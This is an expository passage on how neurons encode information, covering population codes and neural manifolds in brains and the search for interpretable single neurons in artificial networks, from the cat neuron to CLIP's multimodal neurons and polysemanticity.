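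Chang and Tsao tested this by working out a cell's axis during the recording and then making faces for that cell. In one example, they used 144 faces spaced evenly along the axis and along a perpendicular direction. The response changed strongly along the axis but hardly at all in the perpendicular direction, even between faces that looked very different. Cells that responded to only a few faces showed the same pattern, but they fired only near one end of the axis, so the faces that excited them didn't have to look alike. In a separate comparison, the axis model explained 57% of the variation in firing, compared with 42% for a model with one preferred face per cell. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 71%.

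So each of these cells has a precise meaning, but we would struggle to put it into words. No single cell represents a particular person, and a face can be identified only from the activity of the population.

In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) called the rival view a straw man, because researchers had long accepted that populations code faces. They also noted that monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell individual monkey faces apart, and that destroying the brain region containing most face cells barely affects this ability. Successful decoding might therefore reveal information that the monkey doesn't use. They asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked just as well. These are good objections to any claim that the experiment explains how people recognise each other. They have less force against the test with specially made faces,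 because it would have failed if each cell had a preferred face.

More recent recordings show that a cell's axis can change rapidly. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and recalculated each cell's axis every few milliseconds. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, each cell's axis matched the one it used for objects in general and pointed towards faces, which helps to detect that something is a face. Then, for faces but not for objects, the code changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of cells in a middle patch, the axis reversed along the main dimensions that separate faces from other objects, and the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces.

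The same firing rate can thus mean one thing at 80 milliseconds and something else at 130. Chang and Tsao had decoded faces from spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds, a window that includes both stages. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* found that the axis for familiar faces rotates away from the axis for unfamiliar ones late in the response.

### How to find a manifold

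Chang and Tsao knew what the monkeys were looking at and chose the dimensions themselves. In the prefrontal or motor cortex, researchers often don't know which variables matter, so they look for structure in the activity first.

Suppose one cell's firing rate always equals the sum of two other cells' rates. If we plotted the three rates in three dimensions, every point would fall on a flat plane, so two numbers would be enough to specify all three rates. Real populations often show a similar pattern. The activity of a hundred cells may stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which neuroscientists call a neural manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up but may curve overall, like the surface of the Earth.

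To find a neural manifold, researchers count each cell's spikes in short time bins and usually smooth the counts. Each bin then gives one point, with one coordinate per cell. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers keep enough directions to account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 80% or 95%. Gallego and colleagues kept 12, which accounted for about 73% of the variance in recordings of 45 to 91 units.

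Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, warn that cells with high firing rates also tend to vary more, so they can dominate the results of principal components analysis. This method is also limited to flat structures. Isomap, one of several methods designed for curved structures, connects each point to its nearest neighbours and measures distance along these connections. On a circle with a radius of 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. Isomap then lays the points out in fewer dimensions while preserving the distances along the curve as closely as possible. When Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear methods on several sets of recordings, the two types often gave similar results. The nonlinear methods tended to find fewer dimensions when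 the animal's behaviour was more complex, but their results can be harder to interpret.

The word "manifold" often implies more than these methods show. Bayones and colleagues propose calling the output of a linear method a subspace and reserving "manifold" for a shape that recurs in other sessions or animals, has structure that a flat projection misses, and demonstrably constrains the population's activity.

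### The head-direction ring

The clearest example that meets this stricter standard comes from head-direction cells, which have very simple tuning. Each cell fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction and less as the head turns away, so its tuning curve is a bump. Different cells prefer different directions, and together their bumps cover the full circle. As the animal turns once around, activity shifts between cells with adjacent preferred directions until the first ones fire again. The population's activity therefore traces a ring.

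In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered this ring from recordings in mice without using the measured direction of the head. Position on the ring nonetheless matched the direction the mouse was facing. Activity also stayed on the ring during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the head wasn't turning, though it left the ring in other stages of sleep. The brain's own connections must help to maintain the ring, because the senses were not supplying it during REM sleep.

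Population activity takes other shapes when it encodes other variables. Each place cell fires most in one part of a room, and together the cells cover the whole room, so the population's activity covers a curved sheet as a rat explores. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places arranged in a regular lattice. Their combined activity repeats when the rat walks from one lattice point to the next, in either of two independent directions. A surface that closes on itself in two directions is a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, and researchers reported in 2022 that grid cells' activity lies on one.

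De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, showed that such codes cause trouble for linear methods. Consider eight cells that divide a circle between them, with exactly one active at a time. The only variable is direction, but the eight possible patterns lie along eight different axes, all at right angles. Two such patterns lie on a line and three on a plane, so all eight need a flat space of seven dimensions. By contrast, cells with the cosine tuning that Georgopoulos found in the motor cortex trace a perfectly flat circle, because

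b + k cos(θ − θₙ) = b + k cos θₙ cos θ + k sin θₙ sin θ

where θₙ is the preferred direction of cell n. Whatever the number of cells, only cos θ and sin θ change as the arm's direction changes, so two dimensions are enough.

Bump-shaped tuning curves lie between these extremes. Let σ be the width of the bump (its standard deviation) as a fraction of the circle. If the bumps are evenly spaced, how strongly two cells' activity is related depends only on the distance between their preferred directions. The principal components are then waves around the ring, and the variance in a wave with p cycles is proportional to

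exp(−4π²σ²p²)

A narrow bump is made up of many waves, just as a sharp click contains many frequencies. It takes about 0.44/σ components to capture 95% of the total variance. For σ = 0.1, a standard deviation of 36 degrees, that is about five dimensions for a single variable.

The excess grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table gives the approximate number of linear dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance, calculated with De and Chaudhuri's formula for bumps of equal width in every direction.

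| Variables the population encodes | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 24 | 95 |
| 3 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 600,000 | 150 million |

Recording more cells doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes enough neurons and no noise. De and Chaudhuri found similar growth, even if the cells are not sparse, when a cell's response is the product of its responses to separate variables. This happens, for example, when attention multiplies the response to a picture.

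They think the error may be modest for head-direction cells, which have broad bumps and encode only one variable. It is likely to be large for place cells in big spaces, where some cells' bumps cover less than 1% of the area. A researcher who finds a hundred linear dimensions may therefore have found a hundred variables, or three variables encoded by a population of cells with narrow bumps. Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity with curved structures in language models.

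### Testing a manifold by asking an animal to leave it

In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues, in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether a manifold limits what an animal can do or is just a compact description of what it happened to do. They used a brain-computer interface, in which monkeys moved a cursor on a screen through a program called a decoder that turned the activity of cells in their motor cortex into cursor movement. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, this arrangement is useful because the recorded cells are the decoder's only input, and the experimenters define exactly how each pattern of activity moves the cursor.

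At the start of a session, the experimenters recorded the cells' natural patterns and fitted a ten-dimensional manifold to them. They then changed the decoder in one of two ways. After a within-manifold change, the monkey could regain control by using its usual patterns for new purposes, whereas after an outside-manifold change it needed patterns outside the manifold.

The three cells in the earlier example show the difference. The third cell's rate always equals the sum of the other two. If the cursor used to follow the first cell and now follows the second, the monkey only has to learn which of its familiar patterns to produce. But if the cursor now follows the third rate minus the other two, every familiar pattern gives zero, and the cursor doesn't move until the cells break their usual relationship. (Sadtler's outside-manifold changes were less extreme than this.)

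Within a few hours, the monkeys learned to control the cursor well after within-manifold changes, but they were much less successful after outside-manifold changes. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* likewise found that outside-manifold changes disrupted performance more in a simulated network.

This is some of the best evidence that manifolds have consequences, because the experimenters set the task and could predict from the manifold which version would be hard. It shows that some combinations of activity are difficult to produce over a few hours, but not why. Fixed connections between the cells could cause the limit, and so could shared input from elsewhere in the brain. Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could overcome the limit by learning new patterns over several days of training.

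### The population doctrine

By this time, supporters were calling the new view the population doctrine. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, described a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions, but acknowledged that this was a classic idea revived. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, organised the doctrine around five concepts. The state space has one axis per neuron. A manifold is the part of that space the activity occupies. A coding dimension is a direction along which some variable changes, and a subspace is a set of such directions. Dynamics are the rules by which activity moves from one state to the next.

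Subspaces help explain how a monkey can prepare a movement without starting it. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' firing rates. If preparation raises one rate by 5 spikes per second and lowers the other by 5, the population's activity changes but the sum does not, so the muscle stays still. The same cells can therefore be used for both preparation and movement. For the same reason, a face cell can respond identically to two different faces. Bayones and colleagues report similar separations between sensory and remembered information, and between evidence and decisions. In two regions they studied, the population's signals were clearly distinct, but individual cells' responses varied continuously from one type to another instead of falling into matching groups.

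David Barack and John Krakauer made the philosophical difference explicit in *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021). On what they call the Sherringtonian view, we explain thinking by what specific neurons do with the signals they receive and how their connections pass on the results. On the Hopfieldian view, we explain it by representational spaces and movement within them, both implemented by populations of neurons. The second view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who described networks that store a memory as a stable pattern of activity across many units. The name "Sherringtonian" is slightly awkward, because Sherrington also described the brain as a "million-fold democracy". Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view and treat the identities and connections of particular neurons as secondary.

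Gallego and colleagues describe the activity of "neural modes", the directions that span the manifold, as "the fundamental computational unit". In their view, a single neuron gives only a one-dimensional glimpse of this activity. To support this, they compared the manifolds from different tasks and found that the three smallest angles between them averaged about 8, 11 and 15 degrees. A strict threshold for similarity, based on artificial data in which the relations between cells were not preserved, was 31 degrees or more. So the relations between cells stayed much the same across tasks, although single units changed a great deal. Part of the similarity may arise because all the tasks used the monkey's hand or wrist.

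Matthew Perich, Devika Narain and Juan Gallego restated the position in 2025 in *A neural manifold view of the brain*. This is one of the works on which Bayones and colleagues base their stricter definition, which requires a manifold to constrain activity and not just summarise it.

### Summaries, circuits and cell types

Much of the published evidence falls short of this standard. Principal components analysis returns a set of directions for any data, and if neurons have smooth tuning curves, the population's activity will lie on a surface with as many dimensions as there are variables behind it. Finding a ring in head-direction cells therefore adds little to what their tuning curves already show. The ring's persistence during sleep is more informative.

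The experiments themselves may also produce low-dimensional activity. A monkey that reaches for one of eight targets makes few distinct movements, so its neural activity may vary in few ways. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises this possibility, and recordings from the visual cortex support it. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed awake mice a large set of natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons. The variance along the nth principal component fell roughly as 1/n. With 2,800 components, one for each image, the first ten would hold only about 34% of the variance under this rule, and reaching 80% would take about 510. The pattern persisted when the experimenters removed the corresponding regularity from the images, so it was not simply inherited from them. They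 also proved that if the variance fell any more slowly, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the response.

De and Chaudhuri's result suggests how the low-dimensional view could still be right, since a linear method could find many dimensions in a strongly curved surface that has only a few. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, examined that possibility with a method that works on small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. They found few dimensions in artificial networks trained on 20 simple tasks, but many in Stringer's recordings. Exactly how the variance declines across components is less certain. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* concluded that the variance of later components falls faster than 1/n,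 which leaves a larger share in the early ones. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a decline close to 1/n in macaques, though from only 166 neurons.

High dimensionality counts against the claim that brain activity generally lies on simple surfaces. But it does not support the single-neuron view, because 10,000 neurons with hundreds of shared dimensions still form a population code, which is, if anything, harder to summarise.

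A more basic difficulty is that only cells, not neural modes, have axons and send spikes. Vaccari and colleagues, who accept the shift to populations, still call individual neurons the computational components of the network. A receiving cell can respond to a mode if its connections weight the population in the right way, but researchers have to show that such connections exist. Christopher Langdon, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel made this point in 2023 in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, arguing that manifolds reveal an orderly structure in activity but that finding the corresponding structure in the connections remains a challenge. Their clearest example of success is the fruit fly, whose cells for direction are laid out in the brain in an order that mirrors the ring. In that case, a circuit of identifiable cells explains the manifold, so the explanation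 is Sherringtonian.

Researchers still find specialised cells in mammals too. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, part of the frontal region where other researchers had described seemingly random mixtures of variables. The cells fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence. Cells that sent their axons to the striatum carried mainly one variable. Another team found what they called partially mixed selectivity in the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient. Different groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, but each group randomly mixed information about the side of the body and about whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement.

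Vaccari and colleagues suggest that a very selective cell, such as the Jennifer Aniston cell, could be a rare by-product of mixing. If cells combine many variables in random proportions, a few will happen to depend on only one. That may be true in the parietal cortex, but it poorly explains the medial temporal lobe, where more than a third of the responsive units in the 2005 experiment were invariant.

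The shift to populations has gone furthest in research on movement, working memory and decisions, where single cells are hardest to label. Ebitz and Hayden wrote that the population doctrine was "drawing level with" the single-neuron doctrine, not that it had overtaken it. In research on navigation and memory, tuning curves and concept cells remain standard tools, and the best-established manifolds are formed by cells with simple tuning. Even Bayones and colleagues begin their guide to population methods with single neurons and call single-neuron analysis indispensable.

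## The search for meaningful single neurons in artificial networks, 2012 to 2021

While many neuroscientists were turning to populations of neurons, AI researchers were starting to look for meaning in single artificial neurons. Some borrowed questions, and later measures, from research on grandmother cells and concept cells. They also repeated neuroscientists' argument over whether single neurons were the right thing to study.

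### Neurons for faces and cats

In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, presented at a conference in 2012, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could develop a neuron for faces without being told which pictures contained them. They were inspired by the idea of "grandmother neurons" and cited the 2005 recordings from epilepsy patients. They argued that if the network succeeded, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

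The network had nine layers and a billion adjustable connections. It trained for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million still images from YouTube videos. Its objective resembled Olshausen and Field's, except that the penalty on activity applied to small groups of neurons, which made neurons in the same group tend to respond to similar things.

The researchers searched for a face neuron using 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded how accurately the best one separated faces from everything else. The best neuron in the network reached 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would give 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters reached 74%. The neuron also responded to faces that were shifted, resized or turned to the side. When the researchers removed pictures of faces from the training set, the best neuron's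 accuracy fell to 72.5%.

The same search found a neuron for human bodies (76.7%) and one for cat faces (74.8%). The second became famous as the "cat neuron", although it misclassified about a quarter of the pictures. Picking the best of many neurons can make an accidental match look meaningful, but the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network scored only 66% on cats, so most of the cat neuron's advantage over guessing came from training. The experiment showed that a network can develop such neurons without labels. Nobody measured what information about cats the other neurons carried, so the experiment left open whether the network represents cats with one neuron.

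### Random directions

Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by finding the pictures that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied the same method to random directions, each a mixture of many neurons. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a diagonal stroke. The top pictures for random directions seemed to have just as much in common. The same was true of AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to "the space, rather than the individual units", a claim similar to the one supporters of the population doctrine were making about brains.

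Their evidence was a few rows of pictures that they judged by eye. We should also expect this result if a network places similar pictures at nearby points in its activation space, because the pictures furthest along any line will then tend to be neighbours and so look alike. The experiment therefore gave good reason to distrust interpreting neurons by their top pictures, but weaker reason to think that neurons are no better than random directions.

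### The sentiment neuron

Ilya Sutskever, one of Szegedy's co-authors, later helped find a neuron with much stronger evidence behind it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was recurrent, meaning that it read text one character at a time and updated its activations at each step. Its only task was to predict the next character.

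The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, using the network's final activations. The classifier had a penalty that favoured using few units, and it relied heavily on one. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. Fixing it at 1 produced mostly glowing reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced mostly complaints, though some of these contained favourable sentences. This showed that the unit influenced what the network wrote, which top examples alone could not have established.

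The comparison shows that the other 4,095 units add little to what the sentiment unit provides. Radford and colleagues went slightly too far in inferring that the network keeps almost all its information about sentiment in this one unit, because the others might still contain much of the same information. They would have had to train a classifier without the sentiment unit to find out.

They did not know why sentiment had ended up in a single unit. Knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps to predict the rest of the review, which may be part of the reason. They also suggested that the network's design encourages features to align with single units, because it multiplies each unit's activation separately. The same argument explains why the neurons of an MLP form a privileged basis.

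### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They collected images with labels for individual pixels, covering nearly 1,200 concepts that ranged from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They then recorded each unit's responses and measured how well these matched the labelled concepts. They compared this procedure to the one neuroscientists had used to find concept cells.

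For each neuron, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that only 0.5% of all its activations exceeded. They enlarged each of its activation maps to the size of the picture and marked the region above the threshold. They then compared the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept, across the whole collection:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

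Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match. The researchers counted a neuron as a detector if its IoU for some concept was above 0.04, and named it after the concept with the highest IoU.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and the two regions share 77. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area, 77/1,923, or just over 0.04, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector although more than 90% of what it marks is not a lamp. The threshold is still far above chance, since two regions that each cover a random 0.5% of the pixels have an expected score of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

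They also checked the labels with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of 256 neurons. For these neurons, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of human-written labels. Early layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, while later layers had more for objects and their parts.

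The most important experiment tested Szegedy's claim. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated this layer's 256 activations, which gave 256 new directions, each a mixture of neurons. The network's answers don't change if the next layer reverses the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Neurons in this layer therefore matched nameable concepts much better than random directions did, even if the images that most strongly activate a random direction also look alike.

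The experiment also showed that good performance doesn't require interpretable neurons, since the rotated network was just as accurate. Networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's activations, had far fewer detectors too, but were slightly more accurate.

### Silencing selective neurons

Neuroscientists silence cells to find out what depends on them, and in an artificial network this takes one line of code. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether selective neurons matter more than others. They adapted their measure of selectivity from physiology:

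selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the neuron's average activation for the class of pictures that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. One that is active only for dogs scores 1.

The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage (the correlation was 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing more selective neurons tended to do less harm, though mainly in the early layers. In a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, selective neurons again mattered no more than others.

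Morcos and colleagues also found that networks rely more on individual neurons when they memorise. Networks trained on pictures with random labels, which can only be memorised, deteriorated faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures were more robust to losing neurons than the five that did worst. The researchers warned that interpreting networks through highly selective neurons "may be misleading", and pointed to similar findings in neuroscience, including Rigotti's work on mixed selectivity.

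But they acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for the classes the network was trained to recognise. A neuron that detected wheels would help identify cars, buses and bicycles, and would score low because it responded to all three.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on Network Dissection, argued in reply that single neurons matter. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, they repeated the ablations but measured the change in accuracy for each class separately. Silencing a neuron that responded to beds lowered the overall accuracy of a place-recognition network only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Silencing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. Because the network had 365 classes, a 50-point loss in one of them lowers the average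 by only 0.14 points.

More than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer each caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when silenced. Chance doesn't explain the whole effect. The worst of 365 results will often look bad, but silencing random directions did less damage to individual classes. A neuron's selectivity also predicted the damage to its worst-affected class well. On average, a class lost about 28 points when the researchers removed its five most important neurons, and more than 40 when they removed ten. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Each class therefore depended mainly on a small group of neurons, which fits Barlow's cardinal cells better than either a grandmother cell or a dense code.

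Another weakness of single ablations is that removing one neuron may have no effect if several do the same job, which is why the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove thousands of mother cells. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by training networks with an added penalty on class selectivity. The networks did not need class selectivity, and some performed better without it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concluded that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be misleading.

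That conclusion is too strong, because a network that can work without selective neurons may still use them when it has them. Leavitt and Morcos themselves cite a 2018 experiment in which silencing neurons tuned to edges at a particular angle did more harm than silencing less tuned ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important early in learning.

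### How the measure changes the verdict

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended localist codes in 2009, also looked for them in artificial networks. He and his colleagues trained recurrent networks as models of short-term memory and plotted each unit's response to every word. When a network had to remember several words at once, some units became perfectly selective. One was more active for every word containing the letter *j* than for any word without it. Networks trained on one word at a time developed no such units. This supports a classic argument for local codes, that dense patterns become ambiguous when a network has to hold several at once.

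Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, applied the same strict test to small networks that sorted artificial patterns into ten classes. They could test every pattern, so they avoided a standard objection to the Aniston cell, that it might also respond to pictures the patient never saw. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons passed the test.

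Heavy dropout, which silences a random share of neurons at each training step, increased the number of perfectly selective neurons. Networks had 18 on average without dropout and 74 with 90% dropout. Local codes can withstand dropout well, even though dense codes are supposed to tolerate damage better. If 20% of neurons are silent, a dense code always loses about a fifth of its signal, whereas a single local neuron is intact four times out of five, and duplicates raise the chance that at least one survives.

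Researchers who studied larger networks used looser tests and disagreed about what they found. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared the tests on more than 5,000 neurons in AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. A hypothetical neuron shows how far the tests can diverge. In a set of 1,000 classes with 700 photographs each, the neuron has an activation of 20 for 60 photographs of lamps, 5 for another 320, and 0 for the remaining 320. It also has an activation of 5 for 2% of the photographs of other things.

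| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 strongest photographs that belong to one class | 1.00 |
| Selectivity index (Morcos) | average for lamps against average for the rest | 0.95 |
| Informedness | share of lamps above the best threshold, minus share of other photographs above it | 0.52 |
| Recall at perfect precision | share of lamps that score higher than every other photograph | 0.09 |
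| Strict localist test | whether every lamp scores higher than every other photograph | fails |

Fewer than 3% of the photographs that activate the neuron show a lamp, even though the neuron is an excellent lamp detector by the first two measures. Photographs without lamps outnumber those with lamps 999 to 1, so the neuron activates for 13,986 photographs without lamps, even though that is only 2% of them.

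Actual neurons in AlexNet behaved similarly. In one of its last hidden layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9, and none passed the strict test. One neuron seemed to detect monarch butterflies, but more than 99% of the photographs that activated it above its threshold showed something else. The team found the same weaknesses in neurons that other researchers had called object detectors in two newer networks, and concluded that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

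The result also matters for recordings from brains. A neuron that responds to 2% of other pictures will stay silent through 80 of them about one time in five. An experimenter with a typical set of 80 or 90 pictures could therefore easily mistake it for a perfectly selective cell.

Still, the AlexNet comparison, like Morcos's experiment, scored neurons by the classes the network was trained to name, so a neuron that reliably detected fur or wheels would seem to make many false alarms. The comparison is good evidence against neurons that detect whole objects, but much weaker evidence about neurons that detect simpler features.

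### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons did not fit any single concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used a method that starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to increase a neuron's activation. For one neuron in AlexNet's later layers, this produced a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in 2020 by tracing how its neurons combine into small circuits. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers considered whether it detected something the two share, since a cat's eyes look a little like headlights. But when they generated images to activate it, one showed a complete cat's head with whiskers and another the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron computed "cat or car". Unlike the OR cells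 in Barlow's scheme, which combined different views of one thing, this neuron combined two things with no obvious connection. Superposition later became the standard explanation for such neurons, though in 2026 researchers offered a new interpretation of this one.

### CLIP and the Halle Berry cell

The closest parallel to concept cells came from CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and it learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image network. They found neurons that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words, and compared one of them with the Halle Berry cell.

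| Stimulus | Halle Berry cell | Spider-Man neuron in CLIP | Face neuron in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | people's faces |
| Drawings | Berry | Spider-Man and spider-themed icons | no significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider", among others | no significant response |

CLIP's neuron was new in responding to drawings and text as well as photographs. The earlier artificial neuron in the last column detected faces in photographs but did not respond significantly to drawings or text. CLIP also had a neuron for *Star Wars* and one for *Friends* that responded to Jennifer Aniston. Others responded to regions of the world, emotions, seasons or art styles. A yellow neuron responded to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

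The researchers examined one neuron, for Donald Trump, in particular detail. They collected about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees, and a person sorted them into categories without knowing the activations. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. The researchers then searched the internet for photographs of people giving speeches. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked with Trump, activated the neuron more weakly than photographs of Trump did, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced negative activations. The Trump neuron was the only person neuron they found in every version of CLIP they examined.

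This method shows what a strong activation means, but not how many pictures of Trump fail to produce one. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* cautions that such plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall. Weak activations are also far more common than strong ones and can mean something different. For example, a neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium strength it responded mainly to people's ethnicity.

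Besides recording activations, the researchers artificially raised the activation of an emotion neuron on a blank image, which made CLIP score the image as a better match for the corresponding word. The neurons' sensitivity to writing also made it easy to cause misclassifications by adding text to an image. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and writing dollar signs across photographs made CLIP classify 36.4% of them as piggy banks.

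The comparison with human cells is loose. A written name reaches both CLIP's image network and a patient looking at a screen as an image, but the network receives only pixels, while some human concept cells also respond to sounds or smells. CLIP was also trained to connect pictures with words, so a neuron that responds similarly to a face and a name is less surprising than it would be in a network trained only on photographs.

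CLIP's neurons also responded to many related things. Goh and colleagues thought this distinguished them from grandmother cells, and avoided the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into them. Their range of responses is fairly similar to that of the human cells, since the Aniston cell also responded to her co-star. Other CLIP neurons responded to things connected only by spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

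The two studies differ most in how the researchers chose their examples. Quian Quiroga and colleagues applied one statistical test to every responsive unit and reported how many passed. Goh and colleagues looked through thousands of neurons and selected striking ones, so we don't know how many would pass a comparable test. They also checked a sample of 50 and judged 76% interpretable, 18% responsive to several unrelated things and 6% uninterpretable, but "interpretable" is a much easier standard to meet than responding to one person in every form. However, Goh and colleagues could search millions of images for exceptions, which is impossible with a patient.

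### Neurons and the alternatives

By 2021, researchers had good evidence that some neurons respond to recognisable things, that a few of them influence a network's behaviour in the expected way, and that neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, and the rotation experiment could not rule out that directions chosen for their meaning would match concepts better than neurons do.

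*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) found that a face-recognition network needed groups of units to represent attributes accurately, and argued that there is no reason to expect its single units to be tuned to meaningful features. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises, and represents them by combining several neurons. It represents many emotions in the same way. Jealousy, for example, is roughly the success neuron plus the grumpy neuron.

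Network Dissection also assumed that whatever a neuron detects would be among the concepts people had labelled, and that the neuron's strongest activations show its function. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later defence of the method, acknowledges that the method relies on interpretable units emerging during training.

OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the CLIP work, reported that CLIP could often identify the researchers' own photographs as being from San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the concept didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stored it as a direction or as "some other more complex manifold".

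## From neurons to directions and learned dictionaries, 2022 to 2025

Neurons in language models proved harder to interpret than those in image classifiers. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to one. When a polysemantic neuron is active, we can't tell which of its meanings applies, and silencing it affects all of them. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron in an artificial neural network, yet individual neurons have no consistent relationship to the network's behavior.

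From 2022, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network has more features (properties of its input) to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions. A polysemantic neuron would then contribute to several of these directions, and researchers should look for the directions.

### Three features in two neurons

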